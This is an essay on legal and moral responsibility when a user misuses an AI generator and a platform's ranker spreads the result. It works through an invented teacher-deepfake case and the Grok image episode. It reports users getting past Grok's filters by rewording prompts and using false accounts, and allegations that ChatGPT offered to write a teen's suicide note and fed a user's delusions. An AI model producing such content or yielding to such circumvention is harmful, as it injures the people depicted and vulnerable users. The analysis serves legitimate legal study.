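# Who is responsible when a user misuses one AI system and another spreads the result

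## From a prompt to a spreading post: the case and the questions it raises

Tort law (the law of civil wrongs and compensation) and moral philosophy both address responsibility for the misuse of AI, which is harder to assign when the harm passes through more than one system. A generator produces text, images, audio or video from a user's written request, the prompt. A ranker decides which posts each social media user sees, and in what order. A composed AI system consists of two or more separately built systems through which the same content passes. Often a different company builds each part and controls none of the others. Someone who wants to hurt another person can use a generator to make the material and count on a ranker to spread it. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about injuries with several contributors, such as a gun shop and a robber, or two factories that pollute the same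 river. They disagree about how far responsibility extends beyond a deliberate wrongdoer to whoever supplied the means, and this disagreement is now part of lawsuits over generative AI.

In an invented case, a user asks a video generator for a clip of a named schoolteacher committing a crime. The clip looks real. The user posts it on a platform that a different company owns, the platform's ranker shows it to 100,000 people, and the teacher loses her job. Because the user knew the clip was false and wanted her to suffer, this is deliberate misuse, the use of a system by someone who knows and intends the harm.

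Suppose she loses $100,000 in all, and that someone could work out how much she would have lost if parts of the chain had been missing. Courts never get figures this clean, but assuming them lets us compare the results of rival theories of responsibility on the same facts.

| What was in place | The teacher's loss |
|---|---|
| User, generator and ranker | $100,000 |
| User and generator, no ranker | $20,000 |
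| User and ranker, no generator | $10,000 |
| User alone | $5,000 |
| No user | $0 |

Without the generator, the user could still have made a crude fake with ordinary editing software. Only the user's followers would have seen the post if the ranker had not spread it. A crude fake does little damage even if many people see it, because most of them laugh it off, and a convincing one does limited damage if only a few followers see it. The generator by itself adds $15,000 to the damage the user could do alone, and the ranker by itself adds $5,000. The other $75,000 of damage occurs only when a convincing fake reaches a large audience.

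Four groups act in this case, and the order in which they act will matter. First, months before the user types anything, the generator's developer chooses the training data, decides which prompts the product will refuse, and releases it. The user then writes the prompt and posts the clip. The ranker's operator, the company that runs the platform, acts third, although its engineers designed the ranker long before and probably no employee ever looks at the clip. Viewers act last. Some reshare the clip, and others write to the school or send the teacher threats. The school also acts when it dismisses her, but we assume that the clip fools it and that it behaves as most schools would. Courts hold people and companies liable, not software, so "the generator's part" in the harm means the part of the company behind it.

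### Cause, blame and payment

Someone who asks who is responsible for the teacher's loss may want to know who caused it, who is to blame, or who must pay. The answers can differ. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist has caused the injury but deserves no blame. A would-be poisoner who mixes up the bottles is to blame but has caused no harm. An employer often has to pay for damage that a careless employee does at work, even if nobody in charge did anything wrong. In the teacher's case, all three answers include the user, but the user may well have too little money to cover the loss, so the teacher's lawyer will look closely at everyone else in the chain.

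Lawyers divide causation into two parts. The first is factual cause, which they usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the thing in question. Without the user, the teacher would have lost nothing instead of $100,000, so the user is a factual cause of the whole loss. Without the generator, the loss would have been $10,000, so the generator is a factual cause of $90,000. Without the ranker, it would have been $20,000, so the ranker is a factual cause of $80,000. These figures add up to $270,000 because they overlap. The $75,000 that needed all three contributors is counted three times, and the amounts that needed only two are counted twice. The "but for" test identifies the contributors, but dividing the loss among them requires another rule.

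The result also depends on what we imagine in place of the missing part. In a negligence claim, the law compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had still been there but had taken proper care. If a reasonable filter would have refused the prompt about the teacher, the result is the same as if there had been no generator. But the user might have reworded the prompt until it got through, or got the same clip from another company's generator. In that case, the missing filter made no difference to the teacher and was not a factual cause of her loss, however careless the developer was. Rankers raise the same difficulty, because amplification, the extra exposure a ranker gives a post, can only be measured against a stated alternative. The table above uses a feed that shows posts only to followers.

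Any harm has too many factual causes for factual cause alone to settle who is responsible. The teacher's parents are a factual cause of her dismissal, and so is the shop that sold the user a laptop. Legal cause, which American courts call proximate cause, covers only those factual causes that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. Courts ask whether a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, and whether someone else's act came in between in a way that affects liability. The developer can point to the user's free decision to ruin a stranger, which came between the generator's release and the harm. The platform cannot use that decision in the same way, because the user had already acted when the ranker began to show the clip. It would have to point to the viewers and the school. How much weight such arguments deserve is partly a judgement about where responsibility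 ought to stop, which makes legal cause a question for philosophers as much as for lawyers.

Fault concerns the quality of the conduct. The user meant to do harm, which is about as serious as fault gets. Nobody at the developer or the platform meant any, so the complaint against them would have to be carelessness. Perhaps the developer released a video generator that would show any named person committing any crime, or the platform kept recommending the clip after the teacher reported it. The example doesn't establish either, and a developer whose good filter lost to one ingenious user may have done everything anyone could ask. Among viewers, a parent who shares the clip as a sincere warning has made a mistake, while someone who shares it knowing it is fake has joined in the wrongdoing. Legal fault also differs slightly from moral blame, because courts measure conduct against what a reasonable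 person or firm would have done, and a decent person on a bad day can fall short of that.

Liability is the legal duty to pay. It usually follows from harm, cause and fault together, but the law can impose it without proof of fault or withhold it even when all three are present. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if nobody proves that it was careless, although the common test for a defective design brings back much of the inquiry into carelessness by weighing the product's usefulness against its dangers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most claims over what their users post, so a platform could be a cause of the teacher's loss, and at fault for it, and owe her nothing. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, a law review article on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people),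 reports that courts usually confine such claims to the individual offender because of that protection. It also describes the precedent on companies that offer the generator as limited and largely undetermined.

### The Grok episode

The real events closest to the teacher's case began in the last days of 2025. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by then also owned the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. A user could tag Grok's X account beneath someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and the account would publicly post the altered picture. According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), paying users had been able to do this since about August 2024, and the feature reached all users on 24 December 2025.

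People mostly used Grok on other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image. The 97.5 per cent figure covers questions of fact as well as requests for pictures, so it does not give the share of altered photographs that showed somebody other than the requester.

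On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put the total at 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

Estimates of how many of those were sexual vary with who counted and what they counted. The Times team ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41 per cent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of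 sexualized images* reproduces its table, in which 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65 per cent, counted as sexualised. Scaled up to an estimated 4.6 million images, that gives the three million that most news reports repeated. Bouchaud's own sample of 20,000 images came from slightly earlier days, and 53 per cent of them showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar. The report did not extrapolate to a total.

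Most of the gap between 1.8 million and three million seems to come from different definitions. The Times counted only images of women and made a conservative estimate. CCDH also counted images of men and children, and swimwear was enough for an image to qualify. All three counts classified images by what they showed, not by whether the person shown had consented, and some had. According to Baldocchi, the AI-detection company Copyleaks believes the trend began with adult performers who asked Grok for sexual images of themselves. Three million is therefore an estimate of images, and the number of victims is unknown.

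CCDH's figure for children needs even more care. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could move that estimate by roughly a fifth either way. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This is firmer than the count allows, because CCDH used its own broad description rather than a legal definition. The episode was still large, since even the lowest estimate is 1.8 million pictures in nine days.

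X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and about a week later announced that the Grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's separate app and website continued to produce far more explicit pictures.

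The first lawsuits followed within days. On 15 January the writer and influencer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her, some made from childhood photographs. Baldocchi singles out her argument that Grok is a defective product and that xAI should therefore be liable without proof of negligence. xAI countersued in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's user agreement by suing in New York. On 23 January a South Carolina woman filed the *Jane Doe* complaint in California as a proposed class action. Her case most resembles the teacher's. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself, found a bikini version on X the next day, missed work while trying to have it removed, and worried that her employer would see it. The image stayed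 up for three days. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge has since declined to pause the suit or move it to Texas. xAI is now called SpaceXAI (Michigan Public, 2026), and in July it sued one of its own users over such images, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

The *Jane Doe* complaint names only xAI companies as defendants, not the user who asked for the picture, whom most people would blame first. The complaint also applies the "but for" test in textbook form. It lists precautions that other developers take, including filtering sexual material out of the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, and screening prompts. For each one, it alleges that had xAI taken the precaution properly, "the deepfakes would never have been created and posted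 to X."

"Never" is probably too strong. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of non-consensual images on X, cites Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which identified the substitute words users chose to get round Grok's safeguards. Conger and colleagues found that after the January limits Grok mostly stopped producing bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. But the fall to below 10 per cent is good evidence that fairly quick measures could stop most of these pictures, even though the fad may have been fading anyway. A court would still have to ask whether a precaution would have stopped one particular woman's picture. Doe is well placed on that point because the later limits mostly blocked bikini edits like hers.

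Regulators began investigating before St. Clair or Doe sued. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January with a case on the way X built Grok into its platform, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same day, it widened an older case on X's ranker. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI. CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* reports further inquiries in South Korea, Canada and Brazil, as well as Musk's reply that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. By 14 October, Ofcom had reached no provisional finding and had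 narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. A fine from either body would punish the company without compensating the women in the pictures.

### Where the episode and the example part ways

In the teacher's case, unconnected companies run the generator and the ranker, so each can blame the other for the damage. One corporate group ran both Grok and X, so a victim of Grok does not need to work out which system harmed her before choosing whom to sue. The group could also see both what Grok was making and where the pictures went.

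But common ownership did not remove the boundary between the two systems. Vergnolle observes that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and belongs in the reports either way. British law separates the two more sharply. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, which covers the user. The Online Safety Act covers X, where the pictures circulated. But Ofcom explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act generally does not cover what a chatbot makes for one person if the chatbot neither searches the web nor shares the result with other users. Pornography is an exception, and there the duty is to check users' ages.

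The two cases also differ in who published the material. The teacher's enemy makes the clip with one company's system and then posts it on the other's. On X, a user only had to ask, and Grok's own account published the result, which makes it harder for the company to describe it as somebody else's post. According to the text that IT-Online carried, the Commission's widened case includes X's announced switch to a ranker based on Grok, which may further blur the line between generator and ranker.

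The teacher is harmed because other people see the clip and believe it. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered to undress her is harmed as soon as the picture is public, whether or not anyone believes it is real, and a larger audience makes the harm worse. The evidence is weakest on the size of that audience. The Times, CCDH and AI Forensics counted images, not views, so their figures measure what the generator produced but not how many views X's ranker added. X's head of product did announce on 6 January that the platform had just had the highest engagement in its history, in a post that did not mention the pictures.

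## The view that a deliberate user is the sole cause

Many people would say that the user alone is responsible in the teacher's case, because the user set out to ruin her and the companies only ran systems that the user chose to abuse. A long-standing legal doctrine supports at least part of this view. When someone else's act comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm, lawyers call it an intervening act. If that act ends the defendant's liability, they call it a superseding cause. *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the best-known account of which acts end a defendant's liability.

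### Hart and Honoré's rule

English judges tend to quote one passage from the book, which the criminal law blog nzcriminallaw (2007) reproduces. According to that passage, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together.

A person acts freely when nobody forces the choice and no emergency dictates it. *The Oropesa* (1943) is the usual example of an act that was not free. After a collision in heavy seas, the captain of the badly damaged ship set off in a lifeboat for the other vessel, and nine of the men with him drowned when it capsized. The court held that the collision caused the deaths, because it had created the emergency to which the captain was responding. An act is deliberate when the person means the harm, so a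 second driver who carelessly hits a man already lying injured in the road has not acted deliberately. An act is informed when the person knows the facts that matter. If someone swaps a patient's medicine for poison and a nurse unknowingly injects it, the person who made the swap has caused the death. Under the last condition, a getaway driver cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the robber's free choice, because the two acted together.

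In the leading modern case, Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel as Simon Kennedy, wanted something to make him sleep. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in the Journal of Criminal Law, Kennedy told him to take care that he did not go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and died. In 1997 a jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Kennedy* gives his manslaughter sentence as five years. He lost two appeals. In the second, according to a summary by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the judges thought a jury could convict if both men were engaged in the single activity of administering the drug.

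In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed a drug supplier's manslaughter conviction in October 2007. The Court of Appeal had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the person supplied freely injects the drug and dies of it. The Lords answered "never" if that person is a fully informed and responsible adult. Kennedy's heroin was a factual cause of the death of Bosque, the man he supplied, but Bosque knew the facts and freely chose to inject it.

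The moral case for the rule starts from respect for agency. The Lords quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who accepted that urging people to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but denied that it causes them to act in the way that a hot stove causes a kettle to boil. Explaining an adult's considered choice as the effect of somebody else's conduct treats that adult as less than a full agent. It can also make the wrongdoer seem less responsible than he is, since people who attribute part of the teacher's loss to software may attribute less of it to the user.

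The view also has practical advantages. Almost anything people sell can hurt someone, and without some limit the shop that sold the user a laptop would have to defend its precautions in court. A rule that sellers are never responsible for deliberate misuse gives them fair warning, which matters most where prison is at stake. Sellers don't control their customers' decisions, so if their guilt depends on those decisions, it depends partly on luck. The rule is also much easier to plan around than a test of how likely the misuse was.

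But the same court had decided a similar question the other way nine years earlier. In *Empress Car*, a company kept diesel in a tank with no lock on its tap, a stranger opened the tap, and the oil ran into a river. The Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. In *Kennedy* they treated that decision as a reading of one pollution statute, which required no proof of fault. Cherkassky, a law lecturer, argues that courts have applied causation inconsistently in *Kennedy* and two other homicide cases. A kinder reading is that judges decide who counts as a cause partly by asking what the law in question is for. If so, *Kennedy* helps a developer less than it seems to, because the teacher wants compensation and doesn't need anyone to go to prison. Unlike Bosque, she chose nothing, so respecting her enemy's choice leaves her to bear the consequences of someone else's decision.

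### The rule applied to each actor

The rule applies well to the generator's developer. The user acted after the product's release, without pressure, and knowing that the clip was false. The user exploited what the developer had made available, and nobody at the company was acting with the user. If a court followed Hart and Honoré strictly, it would not hold the developer responsible, even though $90,000 of the loss would not have happened without its product.

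Generators that run online complicate this view. Kennedy handed over a syringe and left the room, whereas a hosted generator makes the clip on the developer's own servers after the user has typed the prompt. The company can answer that its software chose nothing, so the clip is still the user's work. That seems right for a single request that nobody noticed, but less so once the company has learned what an account is doing. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman who had supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister saw that the girl was in danger after injecting it and did not call for help. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction for manslaughter. Because she had helped to create the danger, she had a duty to act once she knew, or should have known, that it threatened the girl's life. So the victim's own act does not protect a supplier from responsibility for what the supplier does afterwards.

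The class action against xAI now includes an allegation about this later stage. According to Techdirt, a Wyoming plaintiff claims that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph taken when she was 11. In February xAI reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. She alleges that the company attached only the original, innocent photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address data that would have identified him. If that is true, the stepfather's earlier choices cannot excuse how xAI handled the report.

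The user's act does not relieve the ranker's operator of responsibility, because it came before the ranker spread the clip. The operator would need a later act that was free, deliberate and informed, and in the teacher's case most of the later acts were not informed. The school believed the clip was real when it dismissed her, and so did the parents who passed it on as a warning. Only the acts of viewers who knew it was fake and shared it to hurt her would qualify. Oddly, unless those viewers were acting together with the user, their acts would also relieve the user of responsibility for the harm they added, even though the user had hoped for that harm. The word "normally" in Hart and Honoré's passage would allow a judge to reject that result.

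On the figures in the table, the rule frees the developer from liability but leaves the platform liable for up to $80,000, the part of the loss that depended on the ranker, if the teacher can show that the platform was at fault. The doctrine therefore doesn't make the user the sole cause of the whole loss. The platform could argue that its own conduct came earlier, because its engineers designed the ranker long before the user posted anything. That argument helps if her complaint is that the ranker favours shocking posts in general, but not if it is that the platform kept recommending the clip after she reported it. An American platform would probably rely on Section 230 before it argued about causation.

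The ranker does not reduce the user's responsibility. It is software that sorts posts by predicted interest and makes no free choice. An arsonist is still responsible when wind carries the fire next door, and the user is still responsible when the ranker spreads the clip. The user posted the clip so that it would spread, and is therefore responsible for all $100,000, including the $80,000 that would not have occurred without the ranker.

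### How people judge causes

Hart and Honoré thought they were describing how people ordinarily talk about causes, and psychologists have tested how people do this. *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) found in four experiments that when one person breaks a norm, people see that person as more of a cause of the result and the others involved as less of one.

The fourth experiment showed that this can happen even when nobody does anything wrong. Participants read about a player who flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, and who wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice beat a set total. In one version the total was 2, which two dice beat 35 times in 36. In the other it was 11, which they beat once in 36. The player got heads and a winning roll in both versions, but participants were less willing to credit the coin when the winning roll was unlikely.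 The effect went away when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

Most of the teacher's loss resembles the first game, since $75,000 of it required the user, the generator and the ranker together. People would therefore probably see the developer as less of a cause because the user behaved so badly. This effect does not depend on who acted last, since the coin and the dice landed at the same moment. Jurors might then see the platform as less of a cause too, even though Hart and Honoré's rule does not protect it, because the user's wrong came first. The effect would help a developer less if it had itself broken a norm, for instance by leaving out a filter that its competitors use.

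Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting Explanations from Causal Chains*, studied how far back people go when they explain an outcome. When a chain contained only physical events, participants tended to prefer the most recent one as the explanation. When it began with a human action, they traced the outcome back past the recent event to that action. A second experiment linked this preference to the degree to which people thought the early event was enough to produce the outcome. The finding supports treating the user, not the ranker, as the main cause of the spread. But these experiments measure what people call a cause, and a jury that blames the user for a loss may still think a company should help pay for it.

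### The defence in court

xAI has made the fullest use of the argument so far. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, the company alleges that between 8 December and 18 February he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and asked Grok to make them sexual. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) quotes its account of his method. He "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities", and when Grok's filters blocked a request he reworded it and tried again. In the complaint xAI also describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", a phrase that Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) picks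 out.

These allegations closely match the conditions of Hart and Honoré's rule. The false names and the rewording are evidence that Harwood acted deliberately and knew what he was doing, and the filters are evidence that the company was not acting together with him. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, quotes xAI calling his conduct a "calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

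xAI also wants Harwood to cover what it may have to pay if his victims sue, relying on an indemnity clause in the terms of service. That claim fits badly with the idea that he is the sole cause. If the user's act ended xAI's responsibility, the victims would have no claim against the company, and the clause would cover little beyond xAI's legal fees. The clause is useful mainly if courts reject the sole-cause argument, and even then xAI can recover only what the user can pay.

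As of July, Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit, which went to Judge Reed O'Connor in Wichita Falls, Texas. He also faced separate criminal charges. Microsoft brought a similar case in 2024, but against a group it accused of stealing access to its image generator. Harwood, as far as the reports show, was an ordinary user who kept asking. Other plaintiffs take the opposite view and are suing xAI over Grok, including the city of Baltimore and the British MP Jess Asato, who has sued in London.

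Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026) recounts how Musk set out this view in posts on 14 January. He argued that Grok refuses illegal requests and produces images only when users ask for them, and promised that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Much of his argument depends on this comparison, although a Grok user, unlike an uploader, does not already have the picture. Musk also acknowledged that hostile prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, which he called a bug that the company would fix immediately. Companies normally have to answer for their own bugs, so his account already contains an exception to the rule that users are responsible.

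OpenAI has used a version of this defence against a dead user's family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed the harm "in whole or in part" on Adam's misuse of the product, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use, and called that misuse a direct and proximate cause (PC Gamer).

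The words "in whole or in part" give OpenAI two defences. If the misuse was the whole cause, OpenAI owes nothing. If it was part of the cause, OpenAI can still ask the court to reduce the damages, but it is then arguing about shares of responsibility rather than a sole cause. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is harder to reconcile with the company's own terms of service, because companies rarely prohibit uses they have not foreseen. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI relied on terms that prohibit use by people under 18 and conversations about suicide or self-harm. xAI's terms, which expressly forbid users to undress real people, raise the same difficulty.

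No court has ruled on the misuse defence in the Raine case. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over, although Adam's father had opposed the move (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By August the new judge had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

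A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to deliberate misuse, because the gunman attacked other people. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that the suit should be dismissed because it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Those arguments would fail if the logs showed that it did know, whereas Hart and Honoré's rule depends only on the state of mind of the person who intervened.

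### Users who do not fit the rule

Four months after *Kennedy*, the House of Lords decided *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). An accident at work, for which the employer was responsible, had left a man severely depressed, and he killed himself. The employer argued that his suicide was an intervening act. Lord Bingham, who had also sat in *Kennedy*, rejected this because the man's illness had impaired his capacity, so his suicide was not the voluntary and informed decision of an adult of sound mind. In *Kennedy*, the Lords had made exceptions for the young, the vulnerable, and people who act under duress or by mistake.

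This is a serious problem for OpenAI's defence in the Raine case. OpenAI points to Adam's age to argue that he should not have been using ChatGPT at all, but his age, like his state of mind, is also a reason to doubt that his choice relieves others of responsibility. The same doubt applies to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April to throw out the suit by his estate. The ruling leaves the question of causation open, because OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in the state courts.

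Suppose the teacher's enemy was a 14-year-old pupil. The pupil might fully understand what a fake clip would do to the teacher, and a court could decide either way on whether that understanding makes the choice free. The developer made the same decisions whoever the user was, yet under this view its responsibility depends on the user's age and mental health. That weakens the argument from fair warning, since a company that lets anyone sign up cannot know in advance whether the rule will protect it. A developer that wanted to rely on the rule would have to find out more about its users, or design its safeguards for those whose choices do not count as free.

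The generator can also add something the user didn't choose. Suppose the user asks for a clip of the teacher stealing from a shop, and the generator sets the scene in her classroom and adds a crying child. The user deliberately caused the story about theft, but no one deliberately added the child. If that detail costs the teacher her job, the developer can't use the rule to blame someone else. The user might still become responsible for the addition by watching the clip and posting it anyway. On X, users didn't have that chance to check, because Grok's pictures were public before the person who had asked for them could see them. The Raine family's lawyer makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT, which he says offered to write Adam's suicide note.

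A rule about causation also cannot show that someone did nothing wrong. Kennedy won his appeal against his manslaughter conviction, but supplying the heroin was still a crime, whatever Bosque did with it. Similarly, a developer that released a video generator without any filter for real people's faces would have been careless on the day of release, whether or not anyone later misused it. At most, the user's act can show that the developer need not pay for the resulting loss. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that the law sometimes makes people pay for giving others an opportunity to do harm, without treating them as the cause of that harm. Many courts hold people liable in this way when the danger of that misuse is what made their conduct careless.

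## The view that foreseeable misuse leaves the developer responsible

A court can hold people liable for someone else's crime when their carelessness lay in making that crime easier. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the householder's wife had asked him to shut it. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, so on Hart and Honoré's rule it should have ended the decorator's responsibility, but the Court of Appeal made him pay anyway. Leaving a door unlocked for two hours is careless only because someone might come in and steal, so his duty to shut it would have been worthless to the family if a theft ended his responsibility.

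On this view, if conduct is careless because of the risk that someone else will do wrong, that person's wrongdoing does not excuse it. A developer that should have guarded against users making fake clips of real people cannot defend itself by pointing out that a user made one.

### The American Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in books called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) starts from a position close to Hart and Honoré's. Under section 448, a third person's deliberate wrong or crime normally ends the earlier person's liability, unless the earlier person should have realised that someone might take the opportunity to commit it. Under section 449, which covers the decorator's situation, a third person's act, even a crime, doesn't prevent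 liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the earlier person negligent.

The *Restatement (Third)*, in a 2010 volume, treats carelessness and the extent of liability as separate questions. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct, as when a man lends his car to a friend who is obviously drunk. Section 29 limits liability by scope of risk, which means that careless people are liable only for harms of the kind that made their conduct careless. In a standard illustration, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, and the hunter is not liable for the broken toe because it did not result from that risk. Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act or a force of nature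 also helped cause the harm.

The newer version therefore has no special test for criminals. A court asks which risks made the defendant's conduct careless and whether the harm came from one of them. This avoids the sole-cause view's difficulty with young or mentally ill users. If the defendant was careless in letting anyone make a fake of a real person, the user's age doesn't affect whether the harm falls within the risk.

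The rule applies only to people who were careless, so a developer who took proper care owes nothing under it, however predictable the crime was. The outcome also depends on how a court describes the risk. A judge who describes the hunter's carelessness as "giving a child a heavy object" would reach the opposite result on the toe injury.

### The English cases

English judges accept the principle but apply it sparingly, because their starting point is that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from third parties. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers had taken boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers allegedly went to bed and left the boys unsupervised, and the boys escaped in one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the owner compensation. Lord Reid said that a third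 person's act would normally break the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen", and that a foreseeable possibility was not enough. The yacht's owner could meet that test because boys trying to escape from an island would probably take a boat.

By contrast, the Lords held in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal, that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when young people got in and started a fire that spread to neighbouring properties. Littlewoods had bought the building to demolish it. There had been earlier attempts to start fires there, but neither the police nor the neighbours had told the company. An empty cinema is not an obvious fire hazard, and little short of a round-the-clock guard would have kept determined teenagers out.

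Lord Goff used the case to list the exceptions to the general rule. One applies when the defendant has taken on a responsibility to the victim, as the decorator had, and another when the defendant has control over the wrongdoer, as the borstal officers did. A third applies when a landowner knows that trespassers are creating a danger on the land and does nothing. The exception closest to the situation of a generator's developer covers people who carelessly create a source of danger that others can be expected to set off. Goff's example was a villager who keeps the fireworks for a public display in a shed that everyone in the village knows is unlocked. Mischievous boys get in, set off the fireworks and burn down the house next door.

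Whether a video generator is more like the fireworks or the empty cinema depends mostly on what it will do on request. If it will make a convincing video of any named person committing a crime, it is dangerous in the hands of any spiteful user, however unskilled. If it refuses nearly all such requests, it is closer to the cinema, since only someone determined to get around its refusals will get anything harmful out of it.

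*Empress Car*, the 1998 pollution case about the diesel tank with the unlocked tap, went further than any of these. Lord Hoffmann asked whether the stranger's act was an ordinary fact of life or something extraordinary. Vandalism would count as ordinary, but a terrorist attack probably would not. The test helps victims because it covers much behaviour that is not "very likely" on a given night. But in *Kennedy* the Lords confined the decision to the pollution statute, so the teacher's lawyer would get more help from Lord Goff's fireworks example.

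### How the rule treats the generator's developer

The teacher would first have to show that the developer was careless and identify the risk that made it careless. For example, it would be careless for the developer to release its video generator without any check on requests that name a real person, because some people will ask for damaging clips of people they dislike. After the Grok episode, a developer could hardly say that it did not expect such requests.

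The user's act has to fall within that risk, and it does, since the user asked for exactly such a clip. The user's malice would end the developer's responsibility under Hart and Honoré's rule, but it doesn't here, because malicious users are the main reason for having the check.

The harm also has to be of the kind that made the release careless. A teacher who loses her job because her school believed a fake crime video has suffered the typical harm from such videos. If a driver watched the clip at the wheel and hit a cyclist, the developer would not be liable to the cyclist, because that injury has nothing to do with why the release was careless. The harm can still meet this requirement when a ranker spreads the clip. People who make damaging clips usually post them on social media, and social media companies rank posts, so the developer should have anticipated that the clip could reach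 100,000 viewers.

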